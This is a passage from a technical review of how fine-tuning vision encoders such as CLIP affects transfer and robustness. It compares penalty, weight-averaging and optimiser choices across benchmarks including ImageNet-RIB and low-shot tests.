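| CLIP ViT-B/16 | −2.92 | −0.74 | +0.16 |
| CLIP ViT-L/14 | −2.33 | −0.43 | +0.22 |
| FLAVA ViT-B/16 | −3.94 | −1.10 | +0.04 |
| DINOv2 ViT-B/14 | −2.71 | −0.66 | +0.06 |
| DINOv2 ViT-L/14 | −1.92 | −0.19 | +0.13 |
| MAE ViT-B/16 | −5.10 | −3.03 | −0.94 |
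| MAE ViT-L/16 | −4.26 | −1.82 | −0.12 |

Within each family, the larger Vision Transformers forgot less. MAE forgot the most, perhaps because it was pre-trained only on ImageNet's 1.3 million images, though its training objective also differs from the other models'. LDIFS ended within about a quarter of a point of the original encoder for every model except the smaller MAE, with no sign of a general improvement.

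The size of the loss depends a lot on which test sets are averaged. The same CLIP ViT-B/32 model averages −3.02 here and −1.26 in the first table, which also includes Cars and MNIST. MNIST had little room to improve, so Cars accuracy must have risen by about five points if both averages are correct.

In another experiment, Mukhoti and colleagues fine-tuned one model on SVHN, CIFAR-10 and RESISC45 in turn. They measured changes in accuracy from the best earlier model in the sequence, including the original. On six datasets outside the sequence, probe accuracy fell by 5.1 points with ordinary fine-tuning, stayed level with L2-SP starting from a probed head (−0.01) and rose by 0.1 with LDIFS. The two penalties differed more on SVHN, the first dataset in the sequence, where the final model scored 91.9% with L2-SP and 96.7% with LDIFS.

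Including the earlier training sets at each stage kept SVHN at 97.0%, but accuracy on the six outside datasets still fell by 4.7 points. Reusing old training data protects the tasks in that data, while the feature penalty also protected tasks that had no images in the training data. ZSCL, a continual-learning method designed to preserve CLIP's zero-shot ability, lost 2.8 points on the outside datasets.

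Weight averaging helped every method that Mukhoti and colleagues tested but did not make up for the lack of a feature penalty. They chose the averaging weights by validation accuracy on the fine-tuning dataset and measured the mean Δ<sub>LP</sub> over five other datasets. For ordinary fine-tuning, weight averaging raised this mean from −5.62 to −1.23 after EuroSAT and from −10.98 to −7.20 after SVHN. LDIFS, which uses a feature penalty, scored +1.24 and −0.18 without weight averaging and +1.96 and +0.33 with it.

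### Transfer from ImageNet to similar classes

Morelli and colleagues fine-tuned CLIP ViT-B/16 on ImageNet and tested it on four datasets using class names and the original text encoder. Their method, SAE-FT, limits which units of a sparse autoencoder become active. They took most of the scores for other methods from the StarFT paper.

| Method | CIFAR-100 | CIFAR-10 | STL-10 | Caltech101 | Reported average |
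|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zero-shot | 68.2 | 90.8 | 98.3 | 89.6 | 86.7 |
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 63.6 | 87.7 | 95.3 | 85.7 | 83.1 |
| FLYP | 64.2 | 90.0 | 98.5 | 87.4 | 85.0 |
| CAR-FT | 65.9 | 89.7 | 96.7 | 88.2 | 85.2 |
| WiSE-FT | 69.6 | 91.2 | 98.1 | 87.6 | 86.5 |
| CaRot | 66.7 | 91.1 | 98.7 | 89.0 | 86.5 |
| StarFT | 69.0 | 91.4 | 99.0 | 89.7 | 87.3 |
| L2 feature penalty | 70.4 | 91.9 | 98.7 | 90.0 | 87.8 |
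| SAE-FT | 71.2 | 91.9 | 98.7 | 89.5 | 87.8 |

SAE-FT beats the zero-shot model by 1.1 points, and its average varied by only 0.2 over three runs, so the gain appears to be real for this test. But the plain L2 penalty achieved the same average, so the sparse autoencoder did not cause the improvement in transfer.

These datasets also provide little evidence about transfer to new classes. ImageNet covers all the CIFAR classes and many of Caltech101's general object classes, and STL-10 shares most of its classes with CIFAR-10. Most of SAE-FT's gain comes from CIFAR-100, where it scores 3.0 points above the zero-shot model, while on Caltech101 it scores 0.1 points below. The test resembles covariate shift with differently worded labels, so training on ImageNet could improve recognition of the same objects.

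### Transfer from ImageNet to ten varied datasets

The ten datasets from the prompt-learning protocol, which include flower species, aircraft types, textures and satellite images, are a harder test. Suzuki and colleagues fine-tuned CLIP ViT-B/16 on the full ImageNet training set and again used class names for testing. ARF, SnD and their method, DiVE, all use three million extra captioned images to help preserve the original model's abilities.

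| Test set | Zero-shot | Ordinary | FLYP | SnD | ARF | DiVE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Caltech101 | 88.0 | 78.8 | 87.6 | 89.1 | 88.6 | 88.4 |
| Flowers102 | 71.0 | 16.0 | 39.7 | 49.5 | 46.4 | 66.0 |
| Food101 | 88.5 | 37.3 | 63.3 | 69.6 | 74.5 | 84.3 |
| SUN397 | 65.3 | 39.3 | 52.6 | 58.7 | 63.8 | 64.7 |
| DTD | 44.7 | 29.7 | 36.8 | 38.7 | 40.4 | 47.0 |
| FGVC Aircraft | 24.3 | 4.7 | 8.0 | 11.0 | 13.9 | 22.1 |
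| Stanford Cars | 64.7 | 10.8 | 32.3 | 42.5 | 44.7 | 55.5 |
| Oxford Pets | 89.0 | 80.2 | 77.2 | 79.6 | 83.1 | 88.4 |
| EuroSAT | 55.3 | 15.4 | 38.2 | 42.7 | 35.8 | 51.4 |
| UCF101 | 68.7 | 44.3 | 59.0 | 62.6 | 64.6 | 68.9 |
| **Average** | **66.0** | **35.7** | **49.5** | **54.4** | **55.6** | **63.7** |

Ordinary fine-tuning lowered accuracy by 30 points on average, compared with fewer than four on the datasets Morelli and colleagues used. The losses were smallest on Pets and Caltech101, which overlap most with ImageNet. On flowers, accuracy fell from 71% to 16%. The training runs may also differ, since accuracy on Caltech101, which is in both tests, fell by 3.9 points in one and 9.2 in the other. LP-FT, which starts from a head trained by linear probing, averaged 51.0%, so a better starting head again prevented much of the loss without any penalty.

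DiVE recovered 28 of the 30 points but was still 2.3 points below the zero-shot model. It was more accurate than that model on Caltech101, DTD and UCF101, but 9.2 points less accurate on Cars. DiVE therefore retained most of that model's accuracy but lost some fine-grained distinctions. The same pattern holds for ViT-L/14, where the zero-shot model averaged 72.7%, FLYP 55.4% and DiVE 70.1%. FLYP lost slightly more than it did with the smaller model, so larger models do not always lose less when the test uses class names.

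Fine-tuning on camera-trap pictures lowered average accuracy across the ten datasets to 50.2% with the ordinary method and 65.3% with DiVE. After fine-tuning on satellite images, the averages were 44.6% and 65.1%. DiVE also scored highest on the fine-tuning data in both comparisons, so it did not retain accuracy by failing to adapt.

The next table sets these averages beside the correlation that Suzuki and colleagues measured between pairwise distances before and after fine-tuning on ImageNet.

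| Method | Correlation | Ten-dataset average |
|---|---|---|
| FLYP | 0.825 | 49.5 |
| SnD | 0.847 | 54.4 |
| FLYP with extra training on captioned images | 0.850 | 58.1 |
| DiVE, constraining cosine similarities instead | 0.949 | 61.7 |
| DiVE, image and caption movements matched only | 0.976 | 62.7 |
| DiVE, movements kept close to their average only | 0.978 | 62.9 |
| DiVE, full method | 0.981 | 63.7 |

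The two columns rank the methods in the same order, which supports the claim that preserving the arrangement of features helps transfer. But SnD and the third method differ by 3.7 points in accuracy despite having nearly equal correlations. Every method except FLYP also used the captioned images, and DiVE's accuracy depended strongly on how many it had. With 8,000 images instead of three million, its average fell to 55.2%, so a penalty may protect only the parts of feature space that its images cover.

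Weight averaging raised FLYP's score from 49.5% to 57.3% and DiVE's from 63.7% to 64.6%. Even DiVE with weight averaging stayed below the model's original 66.0%.

### The EuroSAT test with a very low learning rate

Yuan and colleagues fine-tuned CLIP on EuroSAT and tested it with class names on eleven datasets: CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100, DTD, GTSRB, RESISC45, STL-10, ImageNet and four shifted versions of ImageNet. The averages below weight all eleven equally.

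| Method | ViT-B/32 | ViT-B/16 |
|---|---|---|
| Zero-shot | 59.2 | 65.1 |
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 56.8 | 63.4 |
| FLYP | 56.8 | 64.1 |
| CAR-FT | 57.3 | 64.5 |
| Lipsum-FT | 57.3 | 64.4 |
| L2-SP | 57.4 | 64.5 |
| LDIFS | 58.4 | 64.7 |
| CaRot | 59.1 | 65.3 |
| FRR-FT | 59.4 | 65.4 |

Most methods fell below the zero-shot model, including several designed to preserve its behaviour. FRR-FT, which penalises changes in outputs on altered images, finished 0.2 points above the zero-shot model on both encoders. With ViT-B/16, it fell below the zero-shot model on two test sets, by 0.01 and 0.03 points, although Yuan and colleagues write that it never did.

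The peak learning rate was only 10⁻⁷, a hundredth of the rate that Mukhoti and colleagues used. Adam-family optimisers move each weight by at most roughly the learning rate per step, so over about 3,000 training steps a typical weight could have moved by no more than about 0.0003. Such small changes make retention much easier. On RESISC45, ordinary fine-tuning of ViT-B/32 led to a loss of 3.4 points in this test, compared with 28.4 at the higher rate.

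Yuan and colleagues do not report accuracy on EuroSAT, so their test cannot show how much the models learned from it. A method could score well by barely changing the model. FRR-FT's largest gain, 2.0 points on RESISC45 with ViT-B/32, suggests that the model learned something about aerial images, but RESISC45 covers the same kind of land-use scenes as EuroSAT. On five of the six ImageNet-free datasets, the same model's gains were 0.3 points or less.

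### Prompt learning and frozen encoders

CoOp, a prompt-learning method, trains only the prompt and keeps both encoders frozen, so weight distance, feature distance and Δ<sub>LP</sub> are all zero. If small weight changes were enough for good transfer, methods that freeze the encoders should transfer at least as well as the zero-shot model.

Suzuki and colleagues say that prompt learning perfectly maintains generalisation because it leaves the encoders unchanged. This is true if the user returns to the hand-written prompts for other datasets, since that restores the zero-shot model. But CoOp's learned prompts work less well than hand-written ones on classes absent from training, and its successor, CoCoOp, was an attempt to fix this by making the learned vectors depend on the image. Prompt learning can therefore reduce accuracy on new classes without changing the encoders, because the learned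 prompts change the classifier.

Frozen encoders also limit what a model can learn. Mukhoti and colleagues compared CoOp with other methods, including CLIP-Adapter and Tip-Adapter, on the dataset each model was trained on, and averaged the results over the nine fine-tuning datasets other than ImageNet. CLIP-Adapter and Tip-Adapter keep the encoders frozen and adjust their output with a small added module.

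| Method | Encoder weights | Average | GTSRB | SVHN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe | Frozen | 85.1 | 86.7 | 65.5 |
| CoOp | Frozen | 85.3 | 86.8 | 67.3 |
| CLIP-Adapter | Frozen | 85.7 | 87.5 | 69.8 |
| Tip-Adapter | Frozen | 86.0 | 88.0 | 69.2 |
| Ordinary fine-tuning, text head | Trained | 93.0 | 98.5 | 97.3 |
| LDIFS, probed head | Trained | 92.7 | 97.8 | 97.0 |

CoOp kept the encoder intact but scored 7.7 points below ordinary fine-tuning, and 30 points below it on SVHN. LDIFS scored only 0.3 points below ordinary fine-tuning and preserved nearly all of the probe accuracy on other datasets, even though it moves the weights further than L2-SP does. Preserving that accuracy therefore does not require keeping the weights as close as possible to the original ones.

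### Retention, gain and noise

The evidence for retention is strong. On the ten varied datasets, DiVE scored 28 points higher than ordinary fine-tuning and 14 points higher than FLYP, while its average varied by only 0.1 over three runs. LDIFS's advantage in probe accuracy is unlikely to be due to chance because it appears across ten fine-tuning sets and nine encoders, although each result in the main comparison comes from a single run.

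LDIFS's lead over L2-SP when both start from the same probed head is less certain. It averages 0.6 points, and some of Mukhoti and colleagues' figures are inconsistent by more than that. In their weight-averaging comparison, LDIFS scores −0.18 on five test sets after training on SVHN, but the individual results for those sets average +0.61. For ordinary fine-tuning, the two figures are −10.98 and −8.94. LDIFS's lead is more convincing after training on EuroSAT or SVHN, where it is about two points.

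Gains over the original model should be judged by a stricter standard. The increases on SVHN after training on MNIST or GTSRB are too large to be noise, but ordinary fine-tuning also produced large increases, so much of the improvement comes from the related training data. SAE-FT's gain of 1.1 points after training on ImageNet also exceeds its run-to-run variation, but it is mostly on classes that ImageNet contains. A change in captions could produce a difference of similar size. The same zero-shot ViT-B/16 scores 68.2% on CIFAR-100 in Morelli and colleagues' table and 67.0% in Yuan and colleagues'.

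Other small gains are too uncertain to count as improvements. FRR-FT's average lead of 0.2 points over the zero-shot model has no error bars, and neither do LDIFS's gains of 0.2 points or less for the encoders fine-tuned on ImageNet. SAE-FT and the L2 feature penalty are tied. DiVE's 2.3-point gain on DTD is also uncertain, because the test set has only 1,880 images, and sampling alone gives an accuracy near 45% a standard error of about 1.1 points.

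## Small fine-tuning sets and large pre-training sets

Many users have only a few thousand labelled images but can choose between encoders pre-trained on one million to two billion images. More pre-training data usually gives a better starting model, but that model can lose more accuracy on related datasets when it is fine-tuned. In one benchmark, an encoder pre-trained on two billion captioned web images lost 38 points of accuracy on such datasets after fine-tuning, while one pre-trained on ImageNet alone gained a point. Different optimiser settings remove most of that loss, but the model with the most pre-training data still loses more than the others.

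### How ImageNet-RIB works

Researchers usually test robust fine-tuning by training a model on ImageNet and evaluating it on shifted versions of the dataset. In *ImageNet-RIB Benchmark* (2024, revised in 2026), Hwang, Cheung and colleagues instead fine-tune a model on one shifted version and test it on the others, repeating this from the original model for each version. RIB stands for Robustness Inheritance Benchmark. The eight versions are ImageNet-V2, ImageNet-R, ImageNet-Sketch, ImageNet-A, ObjectNet, ImageNet-Cartoon, ImageNet-Drawing and ImageNet-C.

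Let A₀(j) be the original model's accuracy on version j, and A<sub>i</sub>(j) its accuracy there after fine-tuning on version i. The robustness improvement from fine-tuning on i is

$$\mathrm{RI}_i = \frac{1}{n-1}\sum_{j\neq i}\big[A_i(j) - A_0(j)\big]$$

and the benchmark score is the mean over all n versions:

$$\mathrm{mRI} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\mathrm{RI}_i$$

Each bracket is the relative robustness τ for one pair of datasets, so with eight versions the score averages 56 differences. The score excludes accuracy on the version used for fine-tuning. A model that learned nothing would score zero, which is higher than most of the results below.

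The choice of datasets also affects the score. ImageNet-A and ImageNet-R each cover 200 classes, so a model fine-tuned on either gets no examples of the other 800. Its scores for those classes can fall even when its features are intact, as Mai and colleagues found. ImageNet-Cartoon, ImageNet-Drawing and ImageNet-C all start from the same validation photographs. Unless the tester separates the photographs used for fine-tuning from those used for testing, a model can score higher on six of the 56 pairs partly by remembering pictures it trained on.

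### The loss after pre-training on LAION-2B

Ordinary fine-tuning gave an mRI of +1.3 for a ViT-B/16 pre-trained on ImageNet-1K, the standard 1,000-class set, and −38.1 for the same architecture pre-trained on LAION-2B. The LAION-2B model would have had to start 39.4 points ahead to match the ImageNet-1K model after fine-tuning.

Hwang and colleagues also tried several methods for limiting the damage. Elastic weight consolidation (EWC) penalises the movement of each weight in proportion to how strongly the original model's predictions depend on it:

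$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{CE}} + \frac{\lambda}{2}\sum_k F_k\,(\theta_k - \theta_{0,k})^2, \qquad F_k = \mathbb{E}\left[\left(\frac{\partial \log p(y \mid x)}{\partial \theta_k}\right)^{2}\right]$$

F<sub>k</sub> is the Fisher information of weight k, calculated at the original weights θ₀. With λ = 2, moving a weight by 0.1 adds a penalty of 0.1 if its Fisher information is 10, but only 0.001 if its Fisher information is 0.1. L2-SP would add the same penalty in both cases.

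| Method, ViT-B/16 pre-trained on LAION-2B | mRI |
|---|---|
| Linear probe | −2.0 |
| LoRA | −3.6 |
| EWC | −12.5 |
| WiSE-FT | −21.6 |
| LP-FT | −37.1 |
| Ordinary fine-tuning | −38.1 |

Linear probing keeps the encoder frozen, so the two points it loses come from fitting a new head. LP-FT begins with the same step, then loses another 35 points when it trains the encoder. According to feature distortion theory, such losses come from a poor initial head, but here starting with a well-fitted head hardly helped.

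WiSE-FT, which averages the original and fine-tuned weights, does surprisingly badly, losing 21.6 points. Choosing at random between the two models for each image, with probability α of using the fine-tuned one, would lose an expected 38.1α points, or 19.1 at the usual α = 0.5. WiSE-FT does worse than random choice at the same α unless the fine-tuned weights made up at least 57% of the average. On ordinary ImageNet fine-tuning, Wortsman and colleagues found the averaged model at least as good as random choice at every point on the line between the two sets of weights. The LAION-2B model may therefore have moved so far during fine-tuning that this line no longer stays in a region of low error, which overly large training steps could cause.

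LoRA's small loss is less impressive than it looks, because the model barely fitted its training data. In another comparison, Hwang and colleagues used a zero-shot classifier, built from class names, and LoRA's score dropped to −52.5. Training few parameters did not protect the model, because a low-rank change can still be large. The difference may come from the scale of the classifier. CLIP multiplies its similarities by up to 100 before the softmax, and a classifier that keeps this factor also enlarges the gradients that reach the encoder. The encoder would then take bigger steps at the same learning rate.

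### A collapse after training on cars

In the Stanford Cars experiment, Hwang and colleagues compared two CLIP-type models that share an architecture, ViT-B/32, but were trained on different amounts of LAION data. They fine-tuned both on photographs of different car models and measured ImageNet accuracy before and after.

| Pre-training data | ImageNet, before | ImageNet, after | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
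| LAION-100M | 52.5 | 43.9 | −8.6 |
| LAION-2B | 66.6 | 6.8 | −59.8 |

The model with more pre-training data started 14.1 points ahead and finished 37.1 points behind. This is stronger evidence against large-scale pre-training than the comparison with ImageNet-1K, where the training objective and type of image differ as well as the amount of data, but it comes from only one fine-tuning set.

The drop is also weak evidence about the features themselves. If the classifier was built from class names, as a starting accuracy of 66.6% suggests, some of the loss could come from image vectors that no longer line up with the text vectors. Mukhoti and colleagues fine-tuned OpenAI's ViT-B/32 on the same car images at a learning rate of 10⁻⁵, and newly trained linear probes on their other datasets lost only 1.6 points on average. Their measure is more lenient, but the difference is large enough to suggest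 that training on 8,144 car images need not badly damage an encoder pre-trained on hundreds of millions of images.

### Optimiser settings

When Hwang and colleagues repeated ordinary fine-tuning with the AdamW optimiser at a learning rate of 10⁻⁵, the LAION-2B model's mRI improved from −38.1 to −4.8. The earlier training settings had therefore caused about 87% of the robustness loss.

The pre-training sets still ranked in largely the same order by mRI, but mRI measures only the change in accuracy from fine-tuning. Adding that change to each model's starting accuracy puts the model pre-trained on LAION-2B back in first place under these settings. The warning that a larger pre-training set can produce a worse model after fine-tuning therefore applies to the first set of settings but not the second.

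An earlier study, *How to Fine-Tune Vision Models with SGD* (Kumar, Shen and colleagues, 2022), found the same kind of reversal. It compared AdamW with stochastic gradient descent (SGD) on seven encoders and five distribution shifts. Four shifts come from Living-17, FMoW, Camelyon17 and DomainNet (with sketches for training and photographs for testing). The fifth comes from Waterbirds, whose training photographs usually show waterbirds against water and land birds against land. In its test images, the background is unrelated to the type of bird.

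For each combination, they tried six learning rates and chose the one with the highest reference accuracy. The table shows average accuracy on shifted data for five of the encoders. The last column shows results for SGD with the first layer frozen.

| Encoder | SGD | AdamW | SGD, first layer frozen |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP ViT-B/16 | 67.9 | 76.0 | 75.9 |
| CLIP ViT-L/14 | 66.8 | 82.2 | 83.0 |
| ViT-B/16, trained on ImageNet-21k labels | 75.8 | 75.6 | 77.0 |
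| ConvNeXt-B, trained on ImageNet-21k labels | 77.3 | 79.5 | 79.4 |
| BiT ResNet-101 | 74.6 | 74.5 | 75.6 |

CLIP ViT-B/16 trails the supervised model of the same size by 7.9 points with SGD but leads it by 0.4 points with AdamW. CLIP ViT-L/14 ranks last of the seven encoders with SGD and first with AdamW.

For CLIP ViT-B/16, the gap between SGD and AdamW was only 2.1 points on reference data, so reference accuracy was a poor guide to the gap under shift. SGD's results also varied widely between runs. On DomainNet, the 90% confidence interval for the model's shifted accuracy over three runs was ±18 points with SGD and ±1.1 with AdamW.

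Kumar, Shen and colleagues traced the gap between SGD and AdamW to the first layer, which turns image patches into vectors. In Vision Transformers and ConvNeXt, this layer's gradients were far larger than those of the other layers at the start of fine-tuning. SGD applies one learning rate to every layer, so it either changes the first layer too much or the rest too little. AdamW divides each weight's update by a running estimate of its gradient size, which makes the updates more even across layers. Freezing the first layer, which holds less than 1% of the weights in a ViT-B/16, closed the gap for SGD and did not improve AdamW, which fits this explanation. The large gradients seem to come from pre-training. When the team pre-trained the same ResNet with each optimiser, only the AdamW version had unusually large first-layer gradients, and it did worse on shifted data when they fine-tuned it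 with SGD.

In ImageNet-RIB, Hwang and colleagues froze one layer of the LAION-2B model during fine-tuning and got an mRI of −50.1, worse than when they trained every layer. Changes to that layer alone therefore cannot explain the collapse, and the remaining layers may have changed more to compensate.

### Whether more pre-training makes weights more fragile

Fine-tuning settings explain most of the size of the loss, but not why LAION-2B still loses the most under AdamW. Research on language models suggests a possible reason. *Overtrained Language Models Are Harder to Fine-Tune* (2025) reports that longer pre-training can make a model perform worse after it is fine-tuned to follow instructions or handle images. The paper calls this catastrophic overtraining and attributes it to "progressive sensitivity", meaning that later changes to the weights do more damage the longer pre-training lasts.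 It also derives the effect in a linear model that learns its features one after another.

If the same applies to image encoders, pre-training scale and step size are parts of one explanation. Near a minimum, moving the weights a distance s along a direction of curvature h raises the loss by about ½hs². For a model with h = 4, a movement of 1 raises the loss by about 2 and a movement of 0.1 raises it by about 0.02. For a model with h = 1, the increases are about 0.5 and 0.005. Smaller steps remove nearly all of the increase, but it is still larger for the more sensitive model, which is the pattern in ImageNet-RIB.

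A simpler explanation also fits the AdamW results. The LAION-2B model starts with higher accuracy on the shifted sets, so it can lose more and has less to learn from a few thousand drawings. It already saw many renditions in pre-training, whereas a model trained on ImageNet photographs can still gain from seeing some. Wortsman and colleagues found a similar pattern on ImageNet, where BASIC-L, the most accurate starting model, lost the most. The language-model paper also varies the length of pre-training, while the LAION-2B and ImageNet-1K models differ in the variety and labels of their data and in their training objective as well.

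Distinguishing these explanations would require comparing models that differ only in the amount of pre-training, with the step size tuned for each model and accuracy on the fine-tuning data held equal. No independent team appears to have published a replication of, or reply to, the ImageNet-RIB results.

### Fine-tuning on a fraction of the data

Most of the fine-tuning sets in ImageNet-RIB are small. ImageNet-A has 7,500 images, compared with 1.28 million in ImageNet's training set. A small set covers less of the range of images the model will later be used on, and repeated passes over it can lead to overfitting. But it also means fewer training steps for a fixed number of passes.

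Vogt-Lowell and colleagues varied the size of the fine-tuning set by training CLIP ViT-B/32 on random fractions of FMoW's satellite images and iWildCam's camera-trap pictures. The scores on shifted data are accuracy for FMoW and macro F1 for iWildCam.

| Share of training images | None (zero-shot) | 3% | 10% | 30% | 50% | 100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FMoW | 17.8 | 37.9 | 45.2 | 49.9 | 53.1 | 55.6 |
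| iWildCam | 6.6 | 18.2 | 22.1 | 24.6 | 25.4 | 25.4 |

Fine-tuning CLIP on 3% of iWildCam, about 3,900 images or roughly half the size of ImageNet-A, still improved it a great deal. CLIP's lead over an ordinary ViT-B/32 was also largest when data were scarce. On FMoW's shifted images, the lead averaged 10.8 points with 5% of the data or less and 6.7 points with more. This is the opposite of what ImageNet-RIB would suggest about strong pre-trained models and small datasets.

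The two experiments measure different things, though. CLIP's accuracy on camera-trap and satellite images was low before fine-tuning, so it had little to lose there, and Vogt-Lowell and colleagues did not test how much accuracy it lost on other kinds of images. They also chose the learning rate by accuracy on shifted data, which would have ruled out a rate that severely reduced that accuracy.

Mukhoti and colleagues' probes measure forgetting, which shows no simple relation to the size of the fine-tuning set. Ordinary fine-tuning from the text head on DTD's 1,880 textures lowered accuracy on other datasets by 3.0 points, while the same method on SVHN's 73,257 house numbers lowered it by 11.1 points. A fine-tuning set's content and the number of steps taken on it can evidently matter more than its size.

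### Low-shot tests on ImageNet, camera traps and tissue slides

With very few labels, the classifier itself can be the weak point. In *Benchmarking Low-Shot Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts*, Singh, Sarangmath and colleagues (2023) trained models on three small subsets of each of three datasets: about 1, 5 and 13 images per class for ImageNet, 1,370 to 25,931 images for iWildCam, and 3,000 to 30,000 for Camelyon17. In the comparison below, they froze each ViT-B/16 encoder and trained only a new classifier. Each cell gives reference accuracy, then shifted accuracy, averaged over the three subset sizes. DINO pre-trains without labels, here on ImageNet's images.

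| Encoder and classifier | ImageNet | iWildCam | Camelyon17 |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP, zero-shot | 67.9 / 57.4 | 9.7 / 16.8 | 50.5 / 51.6 |
| CLIP, new classifier | 50.8 / 27.5 | 23.8 / 19.1 | 84.9 / 77.3 |
| DINO, new classifier | 56.7 / 22.0 | 27.4 / 19.8 | 86.9 / 84.3 |
| Trained on ImageNet-21k labels, new classifier | – | 16.8 / 16.9 | 85.2 / 81.1 |
| Trained on ImageNet-1K labels, new classifier | – | 22.3 / 18.6 | 83.4 / 83.2 |

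Replacing CLIP's zero-shot classifier, which is built from class names, with one trained on a handful of photographs for each of ImageNet's 1,000 classes lost 30 points on shifted ImageNet data, even though the encoder was unchanged. A user with so few ImageNet labels would do better not to train. The same procedure gained 26 points on Camelyon17, a two-class task on which the zero-shot model does little better than guessing.

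More pre-training data did not guarantee better results here either. DINO, pre-trained only on ImageNet's images, beat CLIP on both iWildCam and Camelyon17, and the ImageNet-1K model beat the ImageNet-21k one on the shifted data from both datasets. The features of the more extensively trained encoders suited these tasks less well. Fragile weights cannot explain the results, because the weights did not change.

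Singh and colleagues then tested methods that also train the encoder, including LP-FT, WiSE-FT and model soups. Only WiSE-FT applied to CLIP improved robustness on all three datasets at every amount of data. With the full iWildCam training set, it scored 4.8 points above the reference model on shifted data, while LP-FT and model soups applied to CLIP scored 6.1 and 4.8 points below it. The reference model was MSN, another encoder pre-trained on ImageNet without labels, so these differences reflect both the method and the switch to CLIP. They do not establish that the method preserved CLIP's own accuracy. For Camelyon17, Singh and colleagues set α, the WiSE-FT mixing weight, to 1. In the usual notation, this keeps only the fine-tuned weights, so averaging did not contribute to the gain on that dataset.

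*Ask Your Distribution Shift if Pre-Training Is Right for You* (Cohen-Wang et al., 2025) distinguishes two reasons a model may fail under distribution shift. It may extrapolate poorly to unfamiliar images, or it may have learned a bias in its training data, such as the link between waterbirds and water. The paper found that pre-training can help with poor extrapolation but not with learned bias. When bias was the problem, fine-tuning on a very small set without that bias could produce a more robust model than fine-tuning on a large, varied set that contained it.
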